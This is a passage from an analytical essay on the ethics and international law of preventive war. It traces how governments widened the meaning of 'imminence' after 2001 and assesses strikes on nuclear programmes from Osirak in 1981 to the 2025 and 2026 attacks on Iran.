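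Luban's argument about bad judgement is also a problem for his exception. Hitler's Germany fits his description of a rogue state very well, but Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union early in the Cold War could have said the same of their target. Luban would have to show that governments can apply the label more reliably than they can forecast an attack.

Another way to loosen Walzer's test is to require a "sufficient risk" instead of a sufficient threat. A threat requires someone who intends harm, but B could endanger A through a badly run chemical plant or a reckless AI project without wishing it any harm. A risk standard can cover these cases, but it drops the requirement of intent, which Walzer used to exclude wars over the balance of power. Luban sees a similar danger in his own theory. If only the size and likelihood of a harm mattered, he says, a state could launch a preventive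 war against a country that emits large amounts of greenhouse gas.

In Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), the political scientist Michael Doyle proposes that states judge a preventive strike by four standards. Lethality is the expected loss of life if nobody removes the threat, and likelihood is the chance that the threat will materialise. Legitimacy covers older requirements such as necessity and proportionality. Legality concerns whether the target created the danger by breaking the law, and how lawful the proposed response would be. For example, A has a better case if B is building its factory in breach of a disarmament agreement than if B is free to build it.

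These standards at least require A to discuss more than its own fear, but A must still weigh them against one another. Suppose A estimates a 2 per cent chance that the factory will lead to a war that would kill a million people. A could call the lethality extreme or the likelihood negligible, and its ministers would probably emphasise whichever figure supported the decision they wanted.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to change the ministers' incentives. In a 2004 article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, they proposed that a state wanting to use preventive force should first put its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial inquiry afterwards. If the inquiry found the state had been wrong about the threat, the state would face penalties, such as compensation. Governments that had blocked a justified action would also be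 held to account. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, under the same system of review.

This would discourage exaggeration, which neither Luban's exception nor Doyle's standards do. John Lango objects that Buchanan and Keohane include traditional just war principles in their scheme without considering how to formulate them, so the reviewers would have no agreed test to apply. Lee objects more broadly that a ban on striking first works partly because it draws a bright line, which even a careful procedure would replace with controversial judgements that are open to bias. He thinks the benefits would have to be very large to make up for this. The inquiry would also have to be able to penalise a powerful state for a mistaken war, and no existing body can reliably do that.

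## How governments have widened imminence since 2001

Since 2001 a few governments have kept the requirement of imminence but broadened what counts as imminent. They did so in speeches, a parliamentary answer and a leaked memorandum rather than in a treaty, and most were thinking of terrorism. The al-Qaeda members who attacked the United States on 11 September 2001 had massed no troops and given no warning, so a state that waited for visible preparations would have waited too long. This is a good reason not to require a state to know exactly when an attack will come, but a much weaker reason to let it strike when it knows the attack is far in the future. Officials have often failed to distinguish between these cases.

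### American, British and UN statements, 2002–2004

President George W. Bush's administration wrote in the 2002 U.S. *National Security Strategy* that "we must adapt the concept of imminent threat" to address rogue states and terrorists. It argued that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. Vattel had also required less certainty that a feared harm would happen when the harm was greater.

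The British government took two positions within seven weeks. On 5 March 2004 Prime Minister Tony Blair, speaking about terrorists and illegal weapons programmes, claimed "a duty and a right to prevent the threat materialising" (quoted in Ashley Deeks, *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*). On 21 April the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, took a narrower view, telling the House of Lords that international law allows force against an imminent attack but not "a pre-emptive strike against a threat that is more remote" (Hansard, 2004). He also denied that Britain had invaded Iraq on any theory of preemption.

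Goldsmith added that the concept of an imminent attack "will develop to meet new circumstances and new threats". He argued that states must be able to defend themselves on evidence of "further imminent attacks by terrorist groups", even if they do not know where an attack will happen or what form it will take. This concession is smaller than it looks, because the word "further" suggests groups that have attacked before, and Goldsmith did not say that states could act without knowing when an attack will happen.

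Later that year a panel appointed by the United Nations Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, rejected unilateral prevention. It accepted that a state may use proportionate force against an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it. It also considered a case much like B's factory, in which a state acquires the means to make nuclear weapons and may intend harm. The panel acknowledged the argument that an early strike can do less damage than a late one, for instance because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive fallout. But it said that a government with good evidence should take it to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. If the Council refused, the panel argued, there would "by definition" be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. To governments impatient with this answer, it replied that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It opposed any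 "rewriting or reinterpretation of Article 51".

The phrase "by definition" is the weak point in the panel's argument. If a threat is not imminent, A has time before the attack, but its chance to prevent the attack may end sooner. If B will move its factory under a mountain next month, A might have only four weeks in which its bombs can reach the target, even if the attack is three years away. Governments that wanted a wider test have relied on cases like this.

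### The white paper on targeted killing

In September 2011 an American drone reportedly killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and reputed al-Qaeda leader, in Yemen. The Department of Justice's draft white paper, *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), is dated that November. The public learned of it in February 2013, when NBC News obtained a copy and the department released a nearly identical one, as Crook (2013) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice 'White Paper' addresses legal basis*.

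The department's lawyers concluded that the government could kill a citizen who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda if capture was infeasible, the operation complied with the law of war, and an informed, high-level official had found that he posed an imminent threat. They wrote that a threat could be "imminent" without "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place "in the immediate future". They argued that the threat from al-Qaeda "demands a broader concept of imminence" that takes account of the window of opportunity for a strike, the chance of sparing civilians and the likelihood of preventing future disasters.

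The argument begins with the claim that some al-Qaeda leaders are always plotting and would attack regularly if they could. The government may not know about every plot, so it can never be confident that no attack is about to occur. It may also get only one good opportunity to strike. On this reasoning, an official may treat such a leader as an imminent threat without knowing of any particular plot.

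The second step treats a lack of evidence that a threat has ended as a reason for using force. The department's lawyers thought that if a leader had recently taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat, and there was no evidence that he had "renounced or abandoned" them, this would support a finding that he still posed one. Webster put the burden of proof on the state that had acted, but this reasoning comes close to putting it on the target, who would probably struggle to supply such evidence while in hiding.

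The lawyers were writing about leaders of an organisation that had killed thousands of Americans and that the United States considered itself at war with. They used imminence partly to answer a question about the constitutional rights of citizens, and they said they were not setting minimum requirements for other operations. But they quoted Goldsmith's remarks about new threats and left out his statement, a few lines earlier, that a state may not attack a more remote threat.

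Readings of this kind drop or loosen the requirement that the attack be close in time, so critics call them elongated imminence. Others use the adjective too. In *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law*, the Australian Attorney-General George Brandis (2017) traces an "elongated" notion of imminence to remarks by Harold Koh, formerly President Obama's State Department legal adviser.

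### Bethlehem's five factors

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups in the *American Journal of International Law*. He had discussed the subject in detail with government and military lawyers from several states conducting such operations. His eighth principle lists five factors for judging whether an attack is imminent.

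Suppose an armed group based in a lawless part of B has bombed A four times in two years. A's intelligence service is confident that the group will attempt a fifth bombing within a year, but does not know the date or the target. The group's chief bomb-maker usually lives in a crowded city, but tonight he is staying at an isolated farmhouse.

| Bethlehem's factor | The bomb-maker's case |
|---|---|
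| Nature and immediacy of the threat | A bombing that may be months away |
| Probability of an attack | High |
| Whether the attack belongs to a pattern of continuing armed activity | Yes, it would be the group's fifth bombing of A |
| Likely scale of the harm if A does nothing | Perhaps hundreds of deaths |
| Likelihood of other chances to act with less harm to bystanders | Low, because he returns to the city tomorrow |

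Only the first factor mentions time, and it also covers the nature of the threat. Bethlehem did not weight the factors, make any of them essential or claim that the list was complete. A can therefore call the bombing imminent even if it is probably ten months away. The fifth factor is the oddest, since A cannot work out when the bomb will go off from where the bomb-maker sleeps tonight. The bomb-maker's location is a good reason to strike tonight rather than tomorrow if A already has a right to strike, but Bethlehem also lets it help to establish that right.

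Bethlehem added that a state does not need specific evidence of where an attack will take place or its precise nature, as long as it has "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that one is imminent. This repeats Goldsmith's concession almost word for word but omits his emphasis on groups that have attacked before.

The United States adopted the factors first. On 1 April 2016, the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, told American international lawyers that his government considered "a variety of factors, including those identified by Sir Daniel Bethlehem" (Egan, 2016, *International Law, Legal Diplomacy, and the Counter-ISIL Campaign*). He limited this to the "initial use of force against a particular non-State actor", meaning an armed group.

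On 11 January 2017 the British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, called Bethlehem's list "the right factors to consider" for attacks by non-state actors and said that Britain "follows and endorses that approach" (*Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*). He went slightly further than Goldsmith and Bethlehem, who had not required a state to know where an attack would come or what form it would take. Wright said that a state will not always know "where and when". He presented this as the settled position of successive British governments, although Goldsmith had not mentioned timing.

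Wright also set a limit, saying it was "absolutely not the position of the UK Government" that a state may use force to stop a threat "from materialising in the first place". Blair had claimed very nearly that right in 2004. On Wright's view, A could attack the bomb-maker, because he is planning a bombing, but not a college whose chemistry students might one day join the group.

Three months later, Brandis said at the University of Queensland that Australia "agrees with and adopts" Bethlehem's formulation, and concluded that imminence "is not simply a question of timing". He too rejected what he called pre-emptive self-defence, meaning force against threats that have "not yet crystallised". Most strategists would call that prevention. In support, he quoted Livy's warning about fearful men, as Grotius had.

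### The attack, the capability and the last chance

These officials all used the word "imminent", but not always for the same event. It can mean that an attack is about to happen, that an adversary is about to gain the capability to attack, or that the defender is about to lose its last chance to stop an attack. The distinction makes little difference in the midnight raid example, because B already has its bombers, they will take off at dawn, and tonight is A's last chance to catch them on the runway.

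In other cases, the three are not all imminent at once. If B's factory opens on Monday but B has no plans for war, only the capability is imminent. If B has resolved to attack in three years and will move its bombers into deep tunnels next week, the attack is distant but A's best chance to stop it is about to disappear. If B is about to fire missiles from submarines that A cannot find, the attack is imminent but A has no chance to stop it.

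Goldsmith and the UN panel focused on the attack itself. The Bush administration came closest to treating capability as enough to justify a strike, since it warned against standing idle while enemies sought "the world's most destructive technologies". The Chatham House principles on self-defence (2005) also take account of capability, but partly as a limit on when a state may strike. It matters under them whether a state or terrorist group has a weapon of mass destruction or only some of the parts, so B's unfinished factory weakens A's case for a strike.

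Wright's position is less clear. He asked how soon the attack would come, but also whether this was "our last clear opportunity to take action", and he summed up the test as "is action necessary now?" Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”—Part I* criticises him for failing to separate two very different ideas of imminence. *Part II* describes the choice as between an imminent attack and an immediate need for defence, and finds Egan's speech unclear as well.

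Wright added to the confusion when he told his audience that the Caroline correspondence had described a "threatened attack" as instant and overwhelming. Webster used those words for the *necessity of self-defence*. His wording could help supporters of a wider test, because the need to act can be instant even when the attack is years away. They would still have to show that there was "no choice of means", which is difficult for a state that has three years to negotiate.

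Brandis was clearer than Wright. He argued that because the timing of a threatened attack is often unknown, a government may use force when the attacker is "clearly committed" to an attack and the government would otherwise miss its "last feasible window of opportunity" to defend itself effectively. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a handbook on the law of cyber operations, had also rejected a test based strictly on timing. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* quotes their view that the critical question is whether a state that failed to act now would be unable to defend itself once the attack began.

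Brandis gave the example of a terrorist group that has hidden bombs in a country and can detonate them from abroad. Its members usually stop using their mobile phones at some point before an explosion, and they have just done so. He thought that a strict test of time would forbid the government to act. That seems wrong. The bombs could go off within minutes, so many people who require an attack to be near would accept a strike. Like Vattel's stranger with a musket, the example is persuasive because the danger may already be at hand. An attack at an unknown time is different from one that A knows is three years away, and the tunnels are a much better test of what Brandis proposed.

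If B has irrevocably decided on war, and bombing is the only defence that will work, Brandis's formula allows A to attack before B moves its bombers into the tunnels. Deeks describes a stricter version of the last-window argument. Its supporters require the enemy to have both the intent and the capacity to attack, and they expect the threat to materialise within a short time. Three years is probably too long. They would let a state bomb a weapons store on concrete intelligence that its owner was about to hand nuclear weapons to terrorists, but not on a general worry that it might do so someday.

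In both versions, the main limit on striking first is the requirement that the attacker be committed. Without it, a state could defend almost any preventive war as its last chance, because a declining state's window of opportunity is always closing. German generals in 1914 and Japanese admirals in 1941 sincerely believed that their countries would never have a better chance. As things stand, A cannot use the last-chance argument to justify attacking the factory, even on the day before it opens, because nothing shows that B has decided to attack. But commitment is harder to prove when the attack is distant. Bombers with their engines running are good evidence of a decision, while a plan for a war in three years may be a contingency plan, or B's next government may cancel it.

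The other limit is that A must have no other means of defending itself. Even after its last chance to bomb the runways, A might still be able to build shelters, find allies, or deter B by threatening to retaliate. Brandis accepted this limit when he said that a state must have no other reasonably available option. Technology also affects how much time a state has to act. Deeks notes that cyberattacks may leave almost no time to respond, but that satellites and drones can watch a site for weeks, which may let a state wait longer before deciding.

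### Egan's claim about conflicts already under way

Egan also claimed that once a state has lawfully used force against a particular armed group, after an actual or imminent attack, international law does not require it to reassess imminence before each later strike, "provided that hostilities have not ended". On this view, most strikes in a long campaign would not have to meet the test of imminence. American policy still called for an assessment of imminence in some counterterrorism operations, but Egan regarded this as the government's choice rather than a legal duty.

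Within a continuous war this is hard to dispute. If B's army has invaded A, A's gunners do not have to show that each enemy battery is about to fire. The comparison fits an armed group less well, because the group may have no capital to capture and nobody with the authority to surrender, may split into factions, and may do nothing for a year. If A kills the bomb-maker and his followers go quiet, A needs some way to tell whether they have given up or are hiding. Egan did not offer one when he described the rule.

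The claim matters more when combined with Bethlehem's factors. A state might judge that a bombing is imminent although it is months away, strike first, and then keep striking for years without asking again whether an attack is imminent. The whole campaign would depend on one early judgement about an attack that never took place. Egan did keep one important check. To pursue the group into another country, a state must have that country's consent or show that its government is "unable or unwilling" to deal with the threat.

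### Whether the wider test is law

Whether the wider test has become customary law depends largely on how many states share these views. Nicholas Tsagourias, writing for the Lieber Institute, names the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia as states that have adopted Bethlehem's approach to imminence. Wright reported that the three countries' attorneys general had discussed the subject with those of Canada and New Zealand, but he mentioned no result beyond an agreement to continue the discussions.

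As evidence of wider practice, Brandis noted that Australia, Canada, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States all cited imminent attacks, or threats of attack, by Islamic State when they told the Security Council why they were using force in Syria. This suggests that they accept self-defence against imminent attacks, but it does not show that they accept Bethlehem's definition of imminence. They also did not need a wide reading of imminence to justify defending Iraq, because Islamic State had already invaded it and Iraq had asked for help.

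On the other side, the Non-Aligned Movement, whose roughly 120 members are mostly African, Asian and Latin American states, has repeatedly insisted that Article 51 is restrictive and should not be rewritten or reinterpreted. The movement was not responding to Bethlehem's list in particular, and some of its members may accept force against an attack that is hours away. But its position is hard to reconcile with a test under which an attack can be imminent even if it is months away. Wright acknowledged that some states had "legitimate concerns" about aggressive neighbours abusing the law. In Britain, the campaign group Rights Watch (UK) called his position "unsubstantiated under international law" in *Most significant shift in a generation* and argued that a threat must be immediate, specific and identifiable. Its criticism may be right, but a campaign group's view is not evidence of state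 practice.

Most governments have not commented on the five factors. Tsagourias argues against dismissing the three governments' views merely because others have not stated theirs. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the others agree. Lawyers normally treat silence as acceptance only when a state had good reason and opportunity to respond. A lecture at an Australian university gives Indonesia or Brazil little reason to protest. Silence after a strike is better evidence of acceptance, though a government may say nothing because it dislikes the target or needs the attacker's friendship.

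The official statements are also less independent of one another than they appear. The Justice Department quoted Goldsmith, Bethlehem repeated his formula, Wright cited Egan and Bethlehem, and Brandis cited all three. Bethlehem had also been one of the experts behind the Chatham House principles, on which Wright and Brandis relied. These lawyers worked for close allies who were fighting the same groups, and some of them were openly trying to shape the law. Egan called his approach "legal diplomacy", and Brandis wanted governments, rather than academics, to control how the law developed. This is not improper, since a customary rule has to start somewhere, but a few allies repeating one another's words is a weak basis for a rule that binds all states.

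Governments have rarely acted on the wider theory either. Deeks notes that the United States defended its drone strikes against al-Qaeda as part of an existing armed conflict. She suggests that states may still argue for a broad right because doing so deters enemies, makes narrower claims look moderate, or prepares the ground for a future strike. In 2015 she thought the law might have moved away from strict imminence, but found too little evidence to be certain. The speeches of 2016 and 2017 add some evidence, but not enough to change that conclusion. Many lawyers no longer treat imminence as a matter of time alone, but Bethlehem's full list is closer to a serious proposal with three powerful sponsors than to settled law.

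### From armed groups to states

Even if the list became law for armed groups, it would not automatically apply to states. Bethlehem wrote it for non-state actors, and Egan and Wright adopted it with that limit. Brandis, who adopted the list in a lecture mainly about terrorism, was less careful about the limit. He stated his last-window test for any "attacker", and his example of a cyberattack would fit a government just as well. The Chatham House principles expressly cover states.

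The strongest reasons for a looser test apply mainly to terrorists. As Deeks explains, many terrorist groups exist to carry out attacks, so they will almost certainly attack when they can. They are hard to deter, and governments often cannot or will not negotiate with them. A state like B has cities it does not want to lose, an embassy that can receive a warning, and many aims besides harming A. A's intelligence service can therefore reasonably infer much more from learning that al-Qaeda is building a bomb than from learning that B is building a bomb factory.

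One of the reasons does apply to states, which can launch a missile or a cyberattack with as little visible preparation as a terrorist needs. A may therefore be unable to learn the time of an attack in advance. If A has strong evidence that B has decided to attack, this supports not requiring A to know the date as well. It does not justify presuming that B has decided, as the Justice Department's lawyers did with al-Qaeda when they reasoned that its leaders were always plotting.

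Governments can also reach different results when they apply Bethlehem's factors to a state, because the factors have no fixed weights. B has no record of attacks on A, the probability that it will attack is uncertain, and A has several years to try something else. An honest government would probably conclude that the factory poses no imminent threat. But a war with B would likely be far larger in scale than any bombing, and a frightened government could let that factor outweigh the rest. Egan's claim about continuing hostilities can be stretched in a similar way. He was discussing armed groups, but Charles Dunlap, a retired American military lawyer writing for Duke University, uses the claim to defend the 2026 attack on Iran, a state that had been on hostile terms with the United States since 1979.

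## Strikes on nuclear programmes, from Osirak to the 2026 Iran war

B's unfinished factory has several real counterparts. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026. The attackers feared nuclear weapons that the three countries had not yet built and might never use.

### The Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel expected Iraq to use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and justified the raid as anticipatory self-defence. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said the raid had to come before the reactor started running, because bombing it later would have spread fallout over Baghdad. *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), by the American law professor Michael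 Schmitt, describes what became known as the Begin Doctrine, the claim that Israel may stop its regional enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons.

The Security Council unanimously rejected Israel's defence. In Resolution 487 it condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, and the United States voted in favour. The United States reasoned, as quoted by Just Security, that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the mere capacity to destroy another state "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for defensive force. Under the second reason, A would need evidence of what B meant to do with its factory, however dangerous the factory was. The Council also said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel.

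People still disagree about whether the raid worked. Its defenders point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The best-known doubters are the political scientists Dan Reiter and Richard Betts, who wrote "The Osirak Fallacy" (2006). Critics argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After losing the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, with far more staff and money. Outsiders learned how large this effort was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

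Both sides have to guess what Saddam Hussein would have done if the reactor had survived. He might have started the secret programme anyway, in which case the raid at least closed one route to a bomb. But the evidence that Iraq's effort grew after 1981 is much stronger than the evidence that the raid delayed it. It took a war and years of inspections to end the programme.

### Syria and the meaning of silence

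In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria that it believed was a nuclear reactor. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later concluded that it very likely was one. Syria is not known to have built a replacement. This was the most successful of the strikes if judged only by what happened to the programme.

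There was little public outcry, but this is weak evidence that states had come to accept such raids since Osirak. Gill, writing for the Lieber Institute, attributes the quiet to secrecy on both sides. Israel did not defend the raid as lawful at the time, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. Syria had failed to report the reactor, which made it hard to protest loudly about losing it. Some governments were probably also relieved that the reactor was gone, but that does not mean they thought the raid was lawful. Gill concludes that neither silence nor expressions of "understanding" show that states believe the law permits such a strike.

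He adds that the ban on force is widely regarded as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that nearly all states would have to agree to any new exception. But he thinks states may sometimes tolerate an unlawful use of force as excusable. His possible examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps the Syrian raid. He argues that in each case a negotiated settlement was virtually impossible and the attackers used no more force than the emergency required.

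### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for a pattern across every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Some of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

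Fuhrmann and Kreps's main finding is that states are more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when they believe its owner might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. They did not find that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. A history of violent conflict between the two states is a strong predictor in their statistical model, with an estimated coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006, which puts it nearly three standard errors from zero. Another team later obtained the same coefficient from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the theory on new cases.

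By this account, A is much more likely to bomb the factory if it has fought B before. That fits Vattel's idea that rulers fear power joined to will better than it fits Fearon's model, in which B's growth alone can lead to war. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because states that have fought often still have a dispute, and a stronger B could demand more in it. The finding about condemnation is also uncertain, because fear of the reaction may be one reason some governments in the data considered a strike but held back.

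### Four views of the attack on Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile facilities, military commanders and nuclear scientists, using about 200 aircraft as well as drones launched from secret bases inside Iran. The United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire ended the fighting two days later.

In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Israel's UN ambassador and foreign minister (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025) told the Security Council that Israel had acted as a last resort against an "existential and imminent threat". They described the attack as the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The last chance to stop Iran from gaining that capability may come long before the last chance to stop an attack. In *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (US Mission to the United Nations,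 2025), the American chargé d'affaires claimed collective self-defence of Israel and said the US aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

Other governments were more divided than in 1981. According to Just Security, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The legal scholar Davit Khachatryan points out in *Israel's Rising Lion* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that Israel's supporters did not explain the legal basis for their support. By Gill's standard, such statements are weak evidence that the law has changed.

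Milanovic wrote within hours that the attack was almost certainly illegal, because Iran was not attacking Israel and Israel had produced no evidence that it was about to. Gill reached the same result even under a hypothetical test that relaxed the time limit for a hostile state that has attacked before and is seeking weapons of mass destruction. The defender would still need persuasive evidence that this state could soon launch a serious attack, had taken concrete steps towards one, and could be stopped only by force. Gill found no such evidence about Iran. He also doubted that the campaign was excusable, since the attackers had killed much of Iran's military leadership and demanded "unconditional surrender" while negotiations were still open.

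Tsagourias, also writing for the Lieber Institute, considers the attack lawful. He treats imminence as a matter of context and relies on Iran's threats, its past attacks through allied armed groups, and the damage a nuclear weapon would do. He also cites the head of the IAEA, who said in April 2025 that Iran was months rather than years from a weapon. His strongest argument is that a country cannot be required to wait for a nuclear strike, because it may be unable to defend itself afterwards. But this does not show that Israel could act before Iran had built a weapon or decided to use one.

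Tsagourias also argues that governments often have to keep their intelligence secret, so a lack of public proof should not automatically defeat a claim of imminence. This is a fair warning against hasty judgement, but as a rule of law it would be hard to reconcile with the Nuremberg tribunal's insistence that claims of self-defence must be open to investigation.

Cohen and Shany agree with Milanovic that a state may not attack to remove a distant threat, but think he applied the wrong test. In their view, Israel and Iran had been at war since at least October 2023. Iran's allies, including Hezbollah and the Houthis, had been fighting Israel, Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at it in 2024, and Iranian leaders kept threatening to do so again. They argue that Israel therefore did not need a separate justification under Article 51 for each new attack. They still require the attack to be necessary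 and proportionate, but would let a state already fighting in self-defence forestall an escalation that is not yet imminent.

Milanovic replied that Israel's leaders had said they were trying to prevent a future nuclear attack, so he saw no reason to judge them by a different aim. He also could not see how occasional Houthi or Hezbollah missile attacks made it necessary and proportionate to bomb nuclear facilities and kill Iran's military leadership.

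### Whether June 2025 was Israel's last chance

Schmitt has defended a version of the last-window doctrine since 2003. The public evidence on each of its three requirements was mixed:

| Requirement | Evidence for Israel | Evidence against Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had called for Israel's destruction for years, most recently in May 2025 | In March, US intelligence judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not revived the weapons programme he suspended in 2003 |
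| Capability | Iran had enough enriched uranium for several warheads, according to the head of the IAEA | Iran had no nuclear weapon |
| Last opportunity | Iran might have finished a weapon quickly and hidden it underground | American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June |

Schmitt thinks lawyers can make a respectable case either way, though Israel's case depends on reading all three conditions liberally. He argues that a government that threatens to destroy its neighbour should bear the risk of being taken at its word. It may be fair for Khamenei to bear that risk, but it is less fair for the Iranians whom the bombs would kill.

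Commitment is the weakest part of Israel's case. Before Iran could attack with a nuclear weapon, it had to decide to build one and then decide to use it. The United States assessed in March that Iran had not decided to build one. Israeli intelligence reportedly believed that Iran was about to test the assembly of a weapon, and if that was correct, the American assessment was out of date. But a state that decides to build a weapon has not necessarily decided to use it, and Khachatryan finds no concrete evidence that Iran's leaders had decided to attack.

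The talks also make it hard to accept that Israel had no alternative. Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and Israel attacked on day 61. Shortly before the attack, Trump said he did not want Israel to strike because "that would blow it". Israel's ambassador in Washington answered that Iran had no intention of giving up its programme. The ambassador may have been right, but the next meeting was only two days away, and nothing made public showed that Iran would have put a weapon beyond the reach of a later strike by then.

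Israel had military reasons to hurry. According to its Foreign Ministry's legal paper, published in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers, earlier fighting had damaged Iran's air defences and weakened its allies, and Iran was rebuilding both. Defence Minister Katz said that Iran was "more exposed than ever". This is a window of opportunity in Van Evera's sense, and it explains why June was a good time to attack, but not why it had to be the last. Israel attacked again eight months later, apparently relying, according to Just Security, on another "last window of opportunity". The 2025 raids may have helped to keep that second window open, but Israel's prediction that it would have no other chance still looks doubtful.

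The effect on Iran's programme was also less final than Trump suggested when he called it "completely and totally obliterated". The strikes did interrupt the programme, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio said shortly before the 2026 war that Iran was not enriching uranium but was trying to regain the ability to do so. But Dunlap's post for Duke University quotes a report that Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the American raid and expelled the IAEA's inspectors soon afterwards. By March 2026 the agency's head could not say for certain where that uranium was. As in Iraq, bombing known sites made it harder for outsiders to see what remained.

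### The 2026 war and the claim of an ongoing conflict

The attack that began on 28 February 2026 was much broader. It killed Khamenei and other leaders on the first day, and the United States also set out to destroy Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy. Nuclear sites were among the targets. Iran's Mission to the United Nations reported strikes on Natanz on 1 and 21 March, and a strike on 17 March that landed 350 metres from the working power reactor at Bushehr.

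Governments were divided again. In Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior military lawyer, lists Russia, China, Spain, Italy, France and Switzerland among the opponents and Australia, Ukraine and Canada among the supporters. Canada's prime minister later called the operation "inconsistent with international law", while still sharing the aim of a non-nuclear Iran. The Security Council had condemned the Osirak strike but did not condemn this operation, and an American veto would have blocked any attempt to do so. The Council did take up the Gulf states' complaint about Iranian missile and drone attacks on them, and adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)*.

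The American ambassador, Michael Waltz, gave the legal case in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026). He claimed self-defence and collective self-defence of Israel, wrote that diplomacy had failed, and described the war as the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". He also argued that any judgement of imminence had to take account of Iran's conduct since 1979. At this point the United States was still using a broad reading of imminence as well as the claim that a war already existed.

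Rubinstein gave up the first argument on 21 April, when he wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" (text reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library). He argues instead that Iran had attacked American forces and Israel for years, directly and through allied groups, so both countries were in an armed conflict with it by June 2025 at the latest. He says that conflict had not ended, because the ceasefire was a pause for negotiations and all sides went on planning for more fighting. He concludes that a state in an ongoing conflict need not ask before each new action whether an attack is imminent.

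For the third step, Rubinstein relies on Egan's 2016 speech about armed groups and says its principle "applies equally" to a war with another state. He goes further than Egan by arguing that the United States did not have to reassess necessity and proportionality either. In case that is wrong, he says the operation met both requirements. He adds in a footnote that the last effective chance to defend a population from an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran obtained a weapon. This argument defends preventive force, since it would allow a strike before Iran had the means to attack or had decided to attack.

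Israel takes the same position on the existing war. The IDF's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), last updated in September, denies that Israel started a new conflict. The Foreign Ministry had already argued in *JUSTICE* that the 2025 operation did not need to meet the conditions for resorting to force, though it claimed the operation had met them.

### Finucane's criticism and the defenders' reply

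Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who helped draft earlier letters of this kind, criticises the American case in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* and in a later reply to Rubinstein. He first disputes Rubinstein's claim that nobody had declared the 2025 war over. Trump had announced its "Official END", and the State Department had listed it among eight wars the president had ended. He also points out that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between that ceasefire and February 2026.

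Finucane's main legal objection is that the argument confuses two bodies of law. *Jus in bello* governs how people fight once an armed conflict exists, and its threshold is low so that it protects as many people as possible. In the Red Cross's view, the capture of a single soldier can be enough. *Jus ad bellum* governs whether a state may use force in the first place. Finucane points out that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but nobody thinks this made Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 lawful.

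He also objects to the use of Egan's speech, which excused states only from reassessing imminence. The US government stated in 2016 that necessity and proportionality continue to limit force during a conflict. Finucane thinks the 2026 war fails the necessity test. Shortly before the attack, Omani mediators said that technical talks would continue the following week, and the attackers reportedly chose the date because they had a chance to kill Khamenei.

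Watkin's defence is more careful than Rubinstein's. He argues that a ceasefire only pauses a war, and that lawyers who examine each attack separately miss the pattern of a long conflict fought partly through armed groups. He says the United States and Iran had been in continuing hostilities since at least 2019. Dunlap quotes the law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, who likewise hold that America's right to defend itself lasts until Iran loses the will or the capacity to continue its attacks.

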